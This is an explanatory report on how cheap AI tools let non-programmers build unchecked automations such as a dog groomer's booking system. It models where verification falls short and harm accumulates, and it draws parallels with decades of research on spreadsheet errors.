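# AI Automations in Work That Never Had a Professional: Where Harm Adds Up and What Could Limit It

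## Work that no professional was doing

AI now lets people with no technical training automate tasks that they used to do by hand or not at all. A shop owner, sports club or household describes a task in ordinary language, and an AI system writes a program for it or carries it out on a schedule. The result may be an app, a script, a recurring workflow or an AI agent (a program that takes actions on its own), and each run needs little or no human action. Often the task is work without a professional, meaning that nobody did it before, or an amateur did, because hiring a qualified person was never worth the cost. A bank or hospital that adopts AI already has trained staff, rules and regulators who can check the results, but work without a professional has little of this oversight.

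In an invented but ordinary case, a dog groomer has 900 customers. One Sunday, the groomer asks an AI tool for a system that takes bookings online, stores each customer's name, address, phone number and notes on the dog, and texts a reminder the day before each appointment. The groomer makes a test booking, gets the text, and starts using the system on Monday without anyone else ever checking it.

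Real businesses build similar things. TechRadar's *The difference between launching now and launching never*, an interview with the head of product at the app-building company Base44, lists a customer booking system first among its examples of small-business projects. Base44's competitor Lovable reports in *A first look at the build economy* (2026) that 80% of the people building on its service have non-technical roles, and that they make customer databases, inventory systems and online shops. The label "non-technical" is imprecise because users chose it themselves, and some of the founders it covers may know a lot about software.

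The groomer is the owner, meaning the person or small organisation that sets up an automation and relies on it. The platform is the company whose tool builds, hosts or runs the automation. The groomer's customers are third parties, meaning people the automation can harm even though they neither built nor chose it.

The groomer's way of working is called vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code with little or no review. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) describes vibe coders as judging the result mainly by running it and, when something breaks, asking the AI again instead of debugging. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, calls the work software development once a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else, however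 much of it the AI wrote.

### What a professional would have supplied

*The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018) argues that professions exist because no one can know everything. It describes a "grand bargain" in which society gives doctors or lawyers the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services, and in return trusts them to look after the expertise in their field.

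Software developers never made that bargain, at least in the United States. *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (Choi, 2021) reports that every US court to consider the matter has declined to treat them as professionals. A jury judges a doctor by the accepted customs of medicine, but it judges a developer by its own idea of reasonable care and may find that an industry-standard checklist was itself deficient. So for the groomer's purposes, "professional" has to mean something looser, a qualified person who does the work for pay. Even in that sense, a good professional provides several things besides the code.

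| What a professional supplies | What the groomer has |
|---|---|
| Competence, including knowledge of the usual mistakes | The AI's skill, which the groomer cannot judge |
| A standard that the work has to meet | One test booking that went through |
| A second look, from a colleague or a tester | Nothing |
| Records of what changed and why | Perhaps a chat history on the platform |
| Insurance against claims for faulty work | A shop policy that may not cover software |
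| Someone to sue | No contractor to claim against |

An AI can replace competence more easily than the other items, because those depend on somebody other than the owner taking an interest. Fawzy and colleagues cite an industry estimate that about a quarter of recent start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator have code written almost entirely by AI, though those companies presumably employ people who can read it.

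Of these items, the second look has the best evidence. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 vibe coders from an online panel, split evenly among non-developers, novices and professional developers. All three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code, including that it can look right and hide deeper problems, but their habits differed. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing an error because they could not understand what the AI had written.

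These are self-reports, and a quarter of the participants whom the researchers could match to an earlier screening had since changed how they described their own experience. A further analysis suggests that the difference between the groups comes from how much coding people do without AI. When the researchers accounted for how people used the tools, the amount of coding done without AI predicted who checks, and the group labels no longer did. Of the non-developers, 46% do no coding without AI. A warning that AI code may be faulty would therefore repeat what most vibe coders already believe, and it would not give the groomer a way to find the fault.

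An oversight gap exists when no one has the skill, the duty and the incentive to check an automation. The groomer has some incentive to check the app but doesn't know how. The platform's engineers have the skill, but little reason to open one groomer's app among many. Customers may have the most to lose, but they cannot see the code.

### Replacing, helping, and doing what nobody would have done

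Marek Kowal's *Substitution, Augmentation, Activation* separates three effects of AI on work. In substitution, the AI does what a person used to do, such as answering simple customer queries. In augmentation, a person still does the work and the AI helps, as when a radiologist uses it to interpret scans. In activation, the AI does work that humans were never going to do. Kowal gives large-scale examples of activation: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and real-time fraud checks across billions of transactions.

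The groomer's reminders are also activation, but for a different reason. No workforce could check billions of payments as they happen, whereas a part-time receptionist could easily text 900 dog owners, but the groomer never found one worth the wage. Kowal advises anyone dealing with activation to stop pretending that there is a human baseline. That advice is sensible for protein structures but fits the groomer less well, because one can say quite precisely what a receptionist or a hired developer would have done.

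Such work is also hard to value. METR (2026), an AI research nonprofit, warns that extra tasks that were not worth prioritising before can inflate estimates of how much AI speeds people up. Suppose a developer would have needed forty hours to build the groomer's booking system and the AI needed one. The gain is whatever the reminders are worth to the shop, which could be a lot or very little. The other thirty-nine hours do not count as savings, because nobody was going to spend them.

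Kowal also recounts a meeting with senior partners at a large audit firm, who had never needed to define adequate work because they could rely on the quality of their people. Now that AI is replacing those people, the partners have to write a definition. The groomer has even less to base one on, because no staff ever did the job.

### Compared with what

A verdict on the groomer's system depends on what one sets beside it, and there are at least three candidates.

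Sometimes the alternative to AI is no help at all. *The Best Available Human Standard* (Mollick, 2023) proposes asking whether the best available AI would do better than the best human who is actually able to help, and notes that "for many people, the Best Available Human is nobody." Mollick's example is a would-be founder with no experienced partner. In a timed 20 minutes, Mollick had an AI suggest ten business ideas, chose the first, and had the AI build a clickable mock-up of a classroom website and criticise it in the role of a teacher. A founder who would otherwise have no mock-up gains from even a clumsy one, and loses 20 minutes if it is useless. But Mollick thought the AI of the time could not do education, health care or mental health work well or safely.

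An amateur's attempt is a harder test. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes an app for managing school trips, which a teacher of children aged 6 to 11 built without expert help and entirely in Romanian. Google AI Studio made significant mistakes, but she finished the app. Teachers already organise trips with their own lists and messages, so the app has to lose track of fewer forms than the lists did, which it might well do. It also has to avoid creating problems that a list in a desk drawer never had.

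Some automations should be compared with a professional's work. Tobias Brunner (2026), in *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*, describes a visit to a medical practice where someone had watched a video about how easy it had become to build software. The practice used a coding agent to make its own patient management system, imported all its existing patient data and published the result on the internet. Established products already do this job, and a beginner's first attempt is worse than those products even if every screen works.

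The groomer's system is hard to judge because it calls for all three comparisons at once. The reminders replace nothing, so they look like pure gain. The calendar replaces a paper diary and is probably better, although nobody could have copied the diary remotely. The customer database does the job of a commercial booking service, and it is the part most likely to fall short, for example in its backups and in who can log in. Anyone who judges the whole system by one part will approve it too quickly if that part is the reminders, and may remove the reminders for no good reason if it is the database.

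### The case for leaving it alone

People who had no professional help can now get some from AI. Susskind and Susskind argue that most people and institutions cannot afford first-rate professionals, "or indeed any professionals." Elena Verna's *The Mom-and-Pop SaaS era has arrived* makes the same argument about software. By Verna's figures, a website used to cost a few thousand dollars and a small app at least five figures, which a local soccer club or a wedding photographer could never justify. Verna works at Lovable, which earns money when such people build things, but the account of past prices is easy to believe. New abilities also seem to matter to users at least as much as speed. The Decoder's *Claude survey* reports on a poll of 81,000 users of Anthropic's model Claude, though it calls the sample significantly biased. Among those who described a specific effect on their productivity,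 48% named a wider range of skills and 40% named faster work.

Requiring the groomer to hire a reviewer would bring back much of the cost that kept the work undone, and the groomer would go back to the diary. The professional's list of virtues also warrants caution. Susskind and Susskind quote George Bernard Shaw's line that professions are "conspiracies against the laity," and Choi notes that the traits US courts look for come from early sociologists whom later critics accused of flattering the established professions.

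Most failures are probably also small and affect the person who caused them. In *Vibe coding, one year later*, Tom Scheinfeldt (2026) describes using Claude to build a personal swimming log as the developers of a favourite app were withdrawing it. If the log miscounts his yards, it misleads only him. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, 65% of non-developers used vibe coding for hobby or creative projects and only 28% for work. Inspecting personal and hobby projects like these would be hard to justify.

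### When the failure lands on someone else

The argument weakens once an automation holds other people's data or handles their affairs. If the groomer's system books two poodles into the same slot, the groomer loses an hour and learns about the fault the same morning. If it leaves the customer list open to anyone who finds the address, the data of 900 households is exposed, and the groomer may never know. The test booking could not have revealed this because it only checked that the system works for someone using it as intended.

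Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) lists a hospital app that exposed summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and a school app that exposed recordings of lessons and data about students. Some of the exposed apps Axios viewed went offline after the companies heard about them, so at least part of the problem was inattention rather than indifference.

It is less clear how often automations affect third parties, but the platforms' own publicity gives some reason for concern. Lovable reports an average of 720 million visits a month to projects built on its service, and eight in ten of the people it surveyed intend to make money from what they build. Verna adds that 35% already earn revenue, which generally means they have customers. This casts some doubt on the idea that hobbyists harm only themselves, though Fawzy and colleagues drew on a general panel, while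 Lovable drew on users of a tool for publishing apps. None of these figures measures failures, but they do show that many amateur-built automations have an audience, and minor faults can add up to considerable harm when thousands of shops share them.

### Why this differs from unapproved software in large firms

Large organisations have a problem that looks similar, but their staff are going around an existing IT department. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review by Fawzy's team, found accounts of analysts and policy staff who built automations and public-facing forms without relying on their IT departments. One person interviewed by Axios described people putting apps into use "on behalf of their company without getting any permission." Once the IT department finds such an app, it can review it, rebuild it or switch it off, and it can discipline whoever ignored the policy.

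Activation also happens inside firms without creating an oversight gap. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This figure is rough because the *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points. Much of the extra work, such as dashboards, small tools and neglected repairs, resembles the groomer's. But the people doing it are engineers and researchers, who described checking Claude's output closely, particularly when the stakes were high. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to Claude.

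The groomer did not bypass anyone, because the business has no department to tell or policy to break. A check on the booking system would have to come from outside, for example from the platform or from a stranger who happens to find the customer list.

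## Why cheap AI leads to many unchecked automations

The groomer could have paid a freelance developer to check the booking system before opening it to customers. Few owners would do that, because the check might cost many times as much as the system. The low price of automations also encourages other owners to build them, and most of the extra ones are worth less than a professional's check would cost.

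### Demand that a high price hides

Latent demand is demand that appears only when the price falls far enough. The groomer never asked a developer for a quote, so nobody counted a lost sale. Business writers call it non-consumption when people go without because every available product costs more than it is worth to them.

A simple model gives some idea of how much demand could be hidden when automations are expensive. Suppose that people build an automation whenever it is worth more to them than it costs, and that the number of possible automations worth more than a given amount is inversely proportional to that amount, so half as many are worth over $200 as over $100. If people build 1,000 automations when a developer charges $2,000 for each, they would build 100,000 when an AI tool lowers the cost to $20.

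Most of the new automations are small. Half of the 100,000 are worth less than $40 to their owners, and 90% are worth less than $200. Together, though, the 99,000 new ones are worth about $9.2 million and cost about $2 million to make. Those worth between $20 and $200 have the same total value as those worth between $200 and $2,000, because each is worth about a tenth as much and there are ten times as many of them. A rule that stopped people from building the small ones would therefore destroy a lot of value, though most of the individual losses would be too small for anyone to complain about.

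The 1/v curve is an assumption. City populations roughly follow it, but the right curve for undone office work is unknown. The same price cut would produce only ten times as many automations if their number fell as 1/√v, and 10,000 times as many if it fell as 1/v².

The price of the tool is also only part of the cost. An owner has to notice the task, describe it, test the result and keep it running. If this takes $200 worth of the owner's time whether a programmer or an AI writes the code, cutting the tool's price from $2,000 to $20 lowers the full cost from $2,200 to $220, and the number of automations rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

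### Cheap to make, expensive to check

Verification cost is what it costs to find out whether an automation's output is right and safe. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy on the idea that this cost falls more slowly than the cost of automating (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do). They define the two costs for each task as follows:

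- Cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge available to the AI)
- Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

Complexity here means how many subtle variables the right answer depends on. The available knowledge includes public information and companies' private data. The time it takes to learn whether a result is right ranges from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a venture capital investment. A longer wait raises the cost of verification even if the inspection takes only minutes, because whoever vouches for the result is responsible for it until then. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how something will fail.

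In the model, automating a task makes sense if it costs less than a human's wage. Verifying the work makes sense if verification costs less than the verification budget, which is the most anyone would pay for safety on that task. These two tests divide all work into four zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | An example from the groomer's shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Sending reminders, which a message to the groomer's own phone can confirm |
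| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Keeping 900 customers' details where strangers cannot reach them |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Trimming a poodle, which its owner inspects on collection |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Judging whether a second shop would do well over five years |

Catalini and colleagues write m_A for the share of tasks that pass the automation test, m_H for the share that pass the verification test, and s_v for the share that pass both. The "measurability gap" is m_A − m_H. They point out that this gap does not directly measure the amount of risky work, because people can verify some tasks that AI cannot do. For example, if 70 out of 100 tasks pass the automation test, 50 pass the verification test and 30 pass both, the gap is 20 tasks, but 40 tasks (70 − 30) could run unchecked.

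In the model, the amount of output that looks right but fails its purpose is also given by a formula, (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a. Here τ is the degree to which the AI does what people intended (from 0 to 1), s_v is now the verified share of the work that AI actually does, and L_a is the total amount of that work. The amount of failed output can therefore grow even while AI improves. If the chance of failure halves and the number of unchecked automations rises a hundredfold, there are fifty times as many failures.

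In the simplified version of the model, the share of tasks worth automating rises in proportion to computing power until it reaches 100%. The share that people can afford to verify stays constant unless experts gain experience, results become visible sooner or budgets grow. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to decline, because experts gain it through routine work that AI is taking over. This matters less for the groomer's shop, because texting dog owners was never a way to learn software. But it could make freelance reviewers scarcer and more expensive.

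These conclusions follow from the formulas, which already contain most of the argument. Computing power appears in the cost to automate but not in the cost to verify, so more computing power can only widen the gap between them or leave it unchanged. The core model takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given rather than estimating them from data. Catalini and colleagues allow for AI that checks other AI, whose cost also falls as computing power grows. But they argue that a builder and a checker of the same design share blind spots, and they represent this with a penalty factor that they assume is much greater than one. A reader who expects AI reviewers to catch most faults could accept the algebra and still reject the conclusion.

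Experienced engineers do seem to consider how much work it takes to check AI output. In Anthropic's interviews with its staff, one engineer praised Claude for tasks where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort." A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something clever and dangerous, and that it took experience to recognise this. The groomer could follow the first engineer's rule for the reminders. The rule is little help for the customer database, because the groomer cannot tell how much validation would be enough.

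The model needs two changes before it applies to work that never had a professional. Its automation test compares the cost of AI with a human's wage, which makes sense only if the alternative is to pay someone. For work that nobody was doing, AI has to cost less than the work is worth, which may be far less than any wage.

The other change is in the budget for checking, since no sensible owner spends more on checking an automation than it is worth. If a check costs $300, only about 6,700 of the 100,000 automations in the earlier example are worth that much. So most latent demand falls into the Runaway Risk zone even if checking gets no more expensive, because the new automations are worth so little. If the price fell to $30, two-thirds of the automations would be worth more than their check, but their owners might still have no good reason to buy one.

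### When skipping the check makes sense

Catalini and colleagues argue that deploying unverified AI is often privately rational, meaning it is the best choice for the person deploying it. Owners compare the cost of a check with their own likely losses and give little weight to other people's losses.

Suppose a freelance developer charges $300 to review an automation that has a 2% chance of failing badly. A failure would cost the owner $1,000 and third parties $5,000. A perfect review would save the owner $20 on average (2% of $1,000), and would save the owner and third parties combined $120 (2% of $6,000). The owner therefore has no reason to spend $300, and even someone who cared equally about everybody involved would advise against it.

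Across 100,000 such automations, we would expect 2,000 failures and $12 million of harm, $10 million of it to third parties. Reviewing them all would cost $30 million, so the reviews are still not worth buying. But at this scale, a shared remedy is worth considering, because a single change could protect every automation. If the platform could make such a change for $1 million, or $10 per automation, the benefit would exceed the cost if the change prevented more than one failure in twelve.

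Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) lists one such change, automatic security scanning, among the company's recent additions. An AI reviewer that cost $10 a time would have to meet the same low standard. A checker that misses most faults could still be worth its price, which weakens the objection about shared blind spots. The objection remains strong where owners put something riskier online than they otherwise would because it passed a check.

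The result depends heavily on the invented numbers, as the following variations show. Each variation assumes that the review catches every fault. If it catches only half, the savings are half as large.

| What changes | Price of review | Most the owner saves | Most that everyone saves | Who gains if the owner buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 | $20 | $120 | Nobody, on balance |
| The chance of failure is 10% | $300 | $100 | $600 | Society, but not the owner |
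| The chance of failure is 35% | $300 | $350 | $2,100 | Both |
| A failure costs third parties $50,000 | $300 | $20 | $1,020 | Society, but not the owner |
| Review costs $50 | $50 | $20 | $120 | Society, but not the owner |
| Review costs $10 | $10 | $20 | $120 | Both |

With the other numbers unchanged, a review is worth its price to society once the chance of failure passes 5%, but to the owner only once it passes 30%, so their interests conflict between those figures. The groomer's shop could easily be in that position because the third-party loss may be higher than $5,000, which is less than $6 for each of the 900 households. If a leak cost each household $16, which is not much for a stolen address and phone number, the review would be worth its price to society even at a 2% chance of failure.

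Expected harm can also vary widely between automations, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 hold sensitive data and account for half of the expected harm. The expected harm is then $1,200 for each of these and about $63 for each of the others. Reviewing only those 5,000 would cost $1.5 million and could prevent up to $6 million of expected harm, if someone can identify them at low cost.

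The platform's change can also cost more than the harm it prevents. If it costs $1 million regardless of the number of customers, the platform needs more than 8,300 automations for the change to be worthwhile, even if it prevents every failure. A platform with 5,000 would pay $200 per automation to prevent $120 of harm. A large platform might not act either, because in this example it bears none of the $12 million.

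Catalini and colleagues blame weak incentives for much of the problem. In their model, those who deploy AI choose how much effort to put into verification, but bear only a fraction of the resulting harm. Their effort falls towards zero as that fraction does. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules and insurance that would make deployers bear more of the harm. In the invented case, the owner bears one-sixth of it. Making the owner pay for all of it would raise the value of a review to the owner from $20 to $120, which is still less than a review costs.

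Full liability would instead change what people build. An owner who pays $20 for the tool and expects to lose another $20 through failures will build any automation worth more than $40. If the owner also had to cover $100 in expected losses to third parties, the automation would have to be worth more than $140. On the 1/v curve, about 70% of the automations that owners would build are worth between $40 and $140, so most of them do more harm than good in this example. A $10 change that prevented every failure would lower the threshold to $30 and make nearly all of these automations worth having. That is a strong argument for fixing the tools rather than discouraging the people who use them, but it assumes that the fix works and that real failures are as costly as the invented ones.

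### Four ways that harm adds up

The $12 million is a sum of separate accidents. If the 100,000 automations fail for unrelated reasons, the total is easy to predict. About 2,000 will fail, and there is a 95% chance that the harm will be between $11.5 million and $12.5 million. An insurer could cover losses like these, since it would know roughly what to charge. But the individual losses are too small and scattered to attract attention.

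Correlated failure means that many automations fail in the same way because they share a model, template, supplier or default (the setting that applies when the owner chooses nothing). Suppose that all 100,000 automations use one template, which has a 2% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If the template has the flaw, they all fail at once, and if it doesn't, none of them fail for that reason.

| How the automations share code | Average harm | What could happen |
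|---|---|---|
| Each owner has separate code | $12 million | Almost always between $11 million and $13 million |
| 100 templates, each with 1,000 owners | $12 million | A 13% chance of no harm, and a 5% chance of $30 million or more |
| One template for everyone | $12 million | A 98% chance of no harm, and a 2% chance of $600 million |

The average number of failures stays the same because it is the sum of the individual chances, and each automation still has a 2% chance of failing. Correlation changes how far the total can stray from that average. If N automations each fail with probability p, and the failures of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. When N is 100,000, even a correlation of 0.01 makes the typical deviation from the average about 32 times as large as it would be if failures were independent. Owners could hardly notice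 a correlation that small, since each sees only one automation.

This calculation assumes that each failure costs the same however many happen together. That may be too optimistic, because 100,000 owners looking for help in the same week would not find it. But a shared fault is easier to discover and repair. One customer's complaint can lead the platform to fix everybody's system, and without shared code there would be no $10 remedy. Shared code may also be better than what each owner would have produced separately, which would lower the 2%.

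Congestion is the harm done when submissions that take little effort to produce fill a queue that people must work through. It can happen even when every automation works correctly. Suppose a town office can answer 100 letters a day and receives 90. In the standard textbook model of a single queue with random arrivals, the average time to an answer in days is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals), which here is a tenth of a day. If residents start using AI to write letters they would not otherwise have written, and the number received rises by a tenth to 99 a day, the average time becomes a full day, ten times as long. Above 100 letters a day, the backlog grows without limit. Everyone waits longer, including people who wrote by hand. Checking the quality of each letter would not prevent this, because the extra letters may all be polite, accurate and worth sending from the writer's point of view.

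Unnoticed faults do more harm the longer they last. A groomer will notice a double booking the same morning, but if the backups stop working in March, the groomer may find out only when the database fails in November. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a program that passes all its tests but relies on a component with a hidden security weakness. The number of faulty automations in use at any moment is roughly the number of new faults a year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If 2,000 automations a year develop a hidden fault and owners find it within a month, about 170 are faulty at a time. If it takes three years, the number is 6,000. So an alert that shortens the delay can prevent a lot of harm even if it doesn't prevent the faults.

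### How many automations there are

All of this matters more if there are many automations. The most detailed public figures come from Lovable. Çıtak (2025), in *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round*, reports that it had nearly 8 million users in November 2025, who were making 100,000 new products a day, or about 700,000 a week. By August 2026, people had created more than 60 million projects on Lovable since its launch in November 2024. Lovable's head of growth, Verna (2026), gives the latest figures in *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, reporting 1.2 million new projects a week and more than a billion monthly visits. At that rate, the 100,000 automations in the invented case would appear in less than a day.

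The company figures do not quite agree. In June 2026 The Next Web put the number of new projects at roughly a million a week. Anthropic's *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude*, a customer case study from about the same stage of Lovable's growth, gives more than 200,000 a day, or 1.4 million a week. This difference matters less than what counts as a project. Someone who starts over four times may have created five projects, and one of Lovable's new features cleans up abandoned apps. The August figures work out to about 15 visits per project a month. If a few popular apps receive most of the traffic, as usually happens online, a typical project has almost no visitors.

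Supabase, which supplies databases and other behind-the-scenes services for apps, has seen a similar rise. PYMNTS's *Supabase Raises $500 Million as AI Agents Spark Database Explosion* reports a 600% increase in databases over the year to June 2026. AI agents now create about 60% of new ones, according to Knight's *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (2026). Arkolith's *Supabase Says AI Tools Push It Past 1M Databases a Week* reports that Supabase's chief executive wrote in August that databases launched or developed by hand were "converging on zero," though he admitted that AI's exact share is hard to define.

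These databases are an even less reliable guide to the number of working automations. Knight quotes a Supabase executive who says agents set up quick, disposable workloads and may abandon them. Databricks' *How agentic software development will change databases* finds that the database compute runs for less than 10 seconds in about half of the apps built by agents. Some of those are probably discarded experiments, and others may be small tools that run briefly when someone needs them. Many also belong to professional developers or to staff in large companies, who at least have colleagues who could check their work.

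Databricks, which sells data services to businesses, also expects the value of each app to fall sharply as building gets cheaper, much as the 1/v model predicts. There is little direct evidence about value. Of the surveyed Lovable users who hope to make money from their projects, just over a third already do. Some have earned five or six figures, but The Next Web notes that Lovable has not disclosed how many. A full distribution of earnings would help test the model, although it would miss tools like the groomer's reminders, which save trouble without directly bringing in money.

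These counts don't show whether people would have done the work anyway. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their own work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. A narrower category, fixes for minor annoyances that people say would normally wait, made up 8.6% of tasks in the company's usage data for Claude Code, its programming tool. So latent demand does exist, at least among engineers with easy access to AI. These figures may not apply to a dog groomer, because engineers already know what software can do and notice chances to use it.

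The best-known objection relies on this difference. Jason Fried's *A bespoke software revolution?* argues that most people do not want to build software, however easy it becomes. A three-person accounting firm wants its paperwork gone and doesn't want a new system to look after, which Fried calls "another job on top of the job." He thinks the people who do build software will mostly be those who already dabbled in it. Fried runs 37signals, which sells ready-made software to small businesses and would lose customers if everybody built their own, but his argument doesn't depend on that. The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *AI, tools and transformation* that the hard part is seeing that a task needs a tool and then working out what the tool should do. Evans describes large companies that gave everyone an AI assistant and found that a few employees used it heavily, while many hardly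 touched it.

In the model's terms, both writers are saying that most of the cost is the owner's time and attention. That is plausible and a good reason to doubt the hundredfold increase. But a minority of dabblers can still be a lot of people, as Lovable's user numbers suggest.

The objection also applies better to apps than to automations in general. Fried expects the same reluctant firms to use AI "for all sorts of things," and Evans notes that a user can now ask the model to do a task directly instead of making a tool for it. An accountant who would never build an app might well tell an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices every Friday. That instruction is also an automation, and it affects the accountant's clients even if the accountant doesn't think of it as software.

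Evans also writes that once a task becomes regular and involves money and risk, companies normally replace the improvised tool with one that has audit, security and maintenance behind it. AI delays this replacement, since a small firm may manage with a shared spreadsheet for much longer. In a one-person shop, only the owner is there to notice that the replacement is overdue.

Private tools are the hardest to count. A script on a laptop or a weekly instruction to a chatbot has no public address and may not appear in any platform's project count. Platform figures include many projects that nobody uses and omit many tools that somebody relies on every day. It is hard to tell which error is larger. Large companies have the same difficulty with their own software. Evans writes that they often don't know how much they have or which of it is in use, including the 10-megabyte spreadsheet that a whole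 department depends on.

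## Spreadsheets, an earlier wave of automation by non-programmers

Since the 1980s, people with no programming training have used spreadsheets to automate their own calculations. A spreadsheet formula calculates a cell's value from other cells, so anyone who writes formulas is writing a small program. Colleagues may rely on that program for years without looking at the formulas. Researchers also started auditing spreadsheets in the 1980s, so there is a long record of how amateurs' automations go wrong.

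The record comes mostly from large organisations, which had accountants and IT departments. But their staff usually built spreadsheets on their own, and nobody had the job of checking the formulas.

### Few wrong cells, many wrong spreadsheets

In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets for set tasks and made errors in an average of only 3.9% of cells (Panko, 2016, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*). Professional programmers do only slightly better, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code in the four large sets of industry records that Panko cites. The bigger difference is in testing. According to an earlier review, *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000), about a third of software development effort goes into formal testing, which spreadsheet builders rarely do.

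Even a low error rate per cell produces many faulty spreadsheets, because one wrong cell can make the final figure wrong. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the chance that a spreadsheet with n distinct formulas contains at least one error as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of distinct formulas that are wrong. When p is 2%, the chance is 40% for 25 formulas, 87% for 100 and 94% for 140.

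In Panko's 2016 review, 94% of 85 working spreadsheets contained errors. Most of the spreadsheets came from commercial auditing firms, and each inspection took several days. A press item about a literature review used the same percentage in its headline, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024). "Critical" is a strong word for such a mixed collection. The samples were small, the auditors had different thresholds, and firms presumably pay for audits of their larger and more worrying spreadsheets.

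In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) counted something as an error only after discussing it with the person who built the spreadsheet. They found errors in 16 of 25 spreadsheets (64%). The table compares this result with some that Panko collected.

| Spreadsheets | What counted as an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 273 in a tax audit reported in 1992 | A mistake large enough to require more tax | 11% |
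| 7 in a tax audit reported in 2000 | The same | 86% |
| 23 audited by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand | A result off by at least 5% | 91% |
| 22 audited by the accountants KPMG | A "major" error | 91% |
| 1,170 built in laboratories, mostly with 25 to 50 cells | A departure from the known solution | 51% |
| 25 from volunteers at five organisations (Powell and colleagues) | A mistake confirmed with the developer | 64% |

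Panko attributes the low early figures to methods that probably missed most errors. That may well be right, since the two tax audits used the same threshold and had very different results, but seven spreadsheets are a small sample.

People miss many spreadsheet errors even when they check carefully. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who searched a spreadsheet for errors found 60% of them on average. In one of these experiments, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than one in ten noticed the three hardest, and nobody found all 14.

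### Complacency or common sense

People who build spreadsheets tend to underestimate how often they make mistakes. In an experiment that Panko describes in the 2000 review, students built a spreadsheet and then estimated the chance that they had made a mistake. Their median estimate was 10%, but 86% of them had made one. When the researchers later asked the class who expected to be among the 14% with no mistakes, well over half raised their hands. In another experiment in the review, business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience did not have significantly lower error rates than undergraduates.

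Panko argues that organisations should test spreadsheets as thoroughly as software companies test code, but they have largely declined to do so. The surveys in Panko's review found few controls, most of them informal. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) reports that businesses rarely turn good practice into written procedures, and that staff mostly ignore those that exist. Croll, a critic of business spreadsheets quoted in Science News, saw almost no quality assurance outside quantitative finance, where software engineers do the work.

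This neglect did not stop spreadsheets from being useful. One survey asked 256 developers to each describe one of their spreadsheets, and 42% named their chief executive as the most senior person who used its data. Most errors also had little or no effect. Of the 117 that Powell and colleagues confirmed, 47 had no effect on any result, often because the wrong cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. Of the 66 others for which they could calculate a percentage effect, 47 changed the figure by less than 10%. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) likewise puts the share of spreadsheets with "show stopper" errors at only about 5%, although it describes significant errors as very widespread.

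Powell and colleagues suggest this may be because developers watch the results that matter to them and fix whatever distorts those, so the errors that survive are mostly in places nobody cares about. Some of the developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and had left it alone because it gave the right answer.

Powell and colleagues did not find that the most important spreadsheets were also the best made, as we would expect if that were the whole explanation. One of the best spreadsheets in their study scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake might give somebody two shifts in a row. By contrast, the spreadsheets that a major financial firm used to calculate billions of dollars in tax liabilities were error-prone and hard to understand. The largest single error in the study exceeded $100 million. The study covered only 25 volunteered spreadsheets,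 so these are impressions more than measurements, but they suggest that people skip checks out of habit as well as good judgement.

One critique of the study, *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), examines the same team's earlier audit of 50 spreadsheets, which found errors in roughly 1% to 2% of formula cells. The auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each file and never spoke to its author, so they probably missed mistakes that only someone familiar with the business would recognise. In the later study, the auditors raised 381 issues, but after they consulted the developers, fewer than a third proved to be errors.

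Organisations also left simple protections unused. Users sometimes type a number over a formula they haven't noticed, which gives the right answer at the time but wrong ones later. One survey found this in about 30% of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets. Excel and similar programs can lock formula cells to prevent it, but Panko reports that at most half of spreadsheets use the lock.

### Genes that turned into dates

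Biologists refer to genes by short symbols, such as MARCH1 and SEPT2. If someone types or pastes these into Microsoft Excel, the program by default converts them to "1-Mar" and "2-Sep" without notice. It also converts some laboratory identifiers to very large numbers, so 2310009E13 becomes 2.31E+13. The date conversion presumably saves time for the many users who want dates. Researchers described the problem and some workarounds in *BMC Bioinformatics* in 2004.

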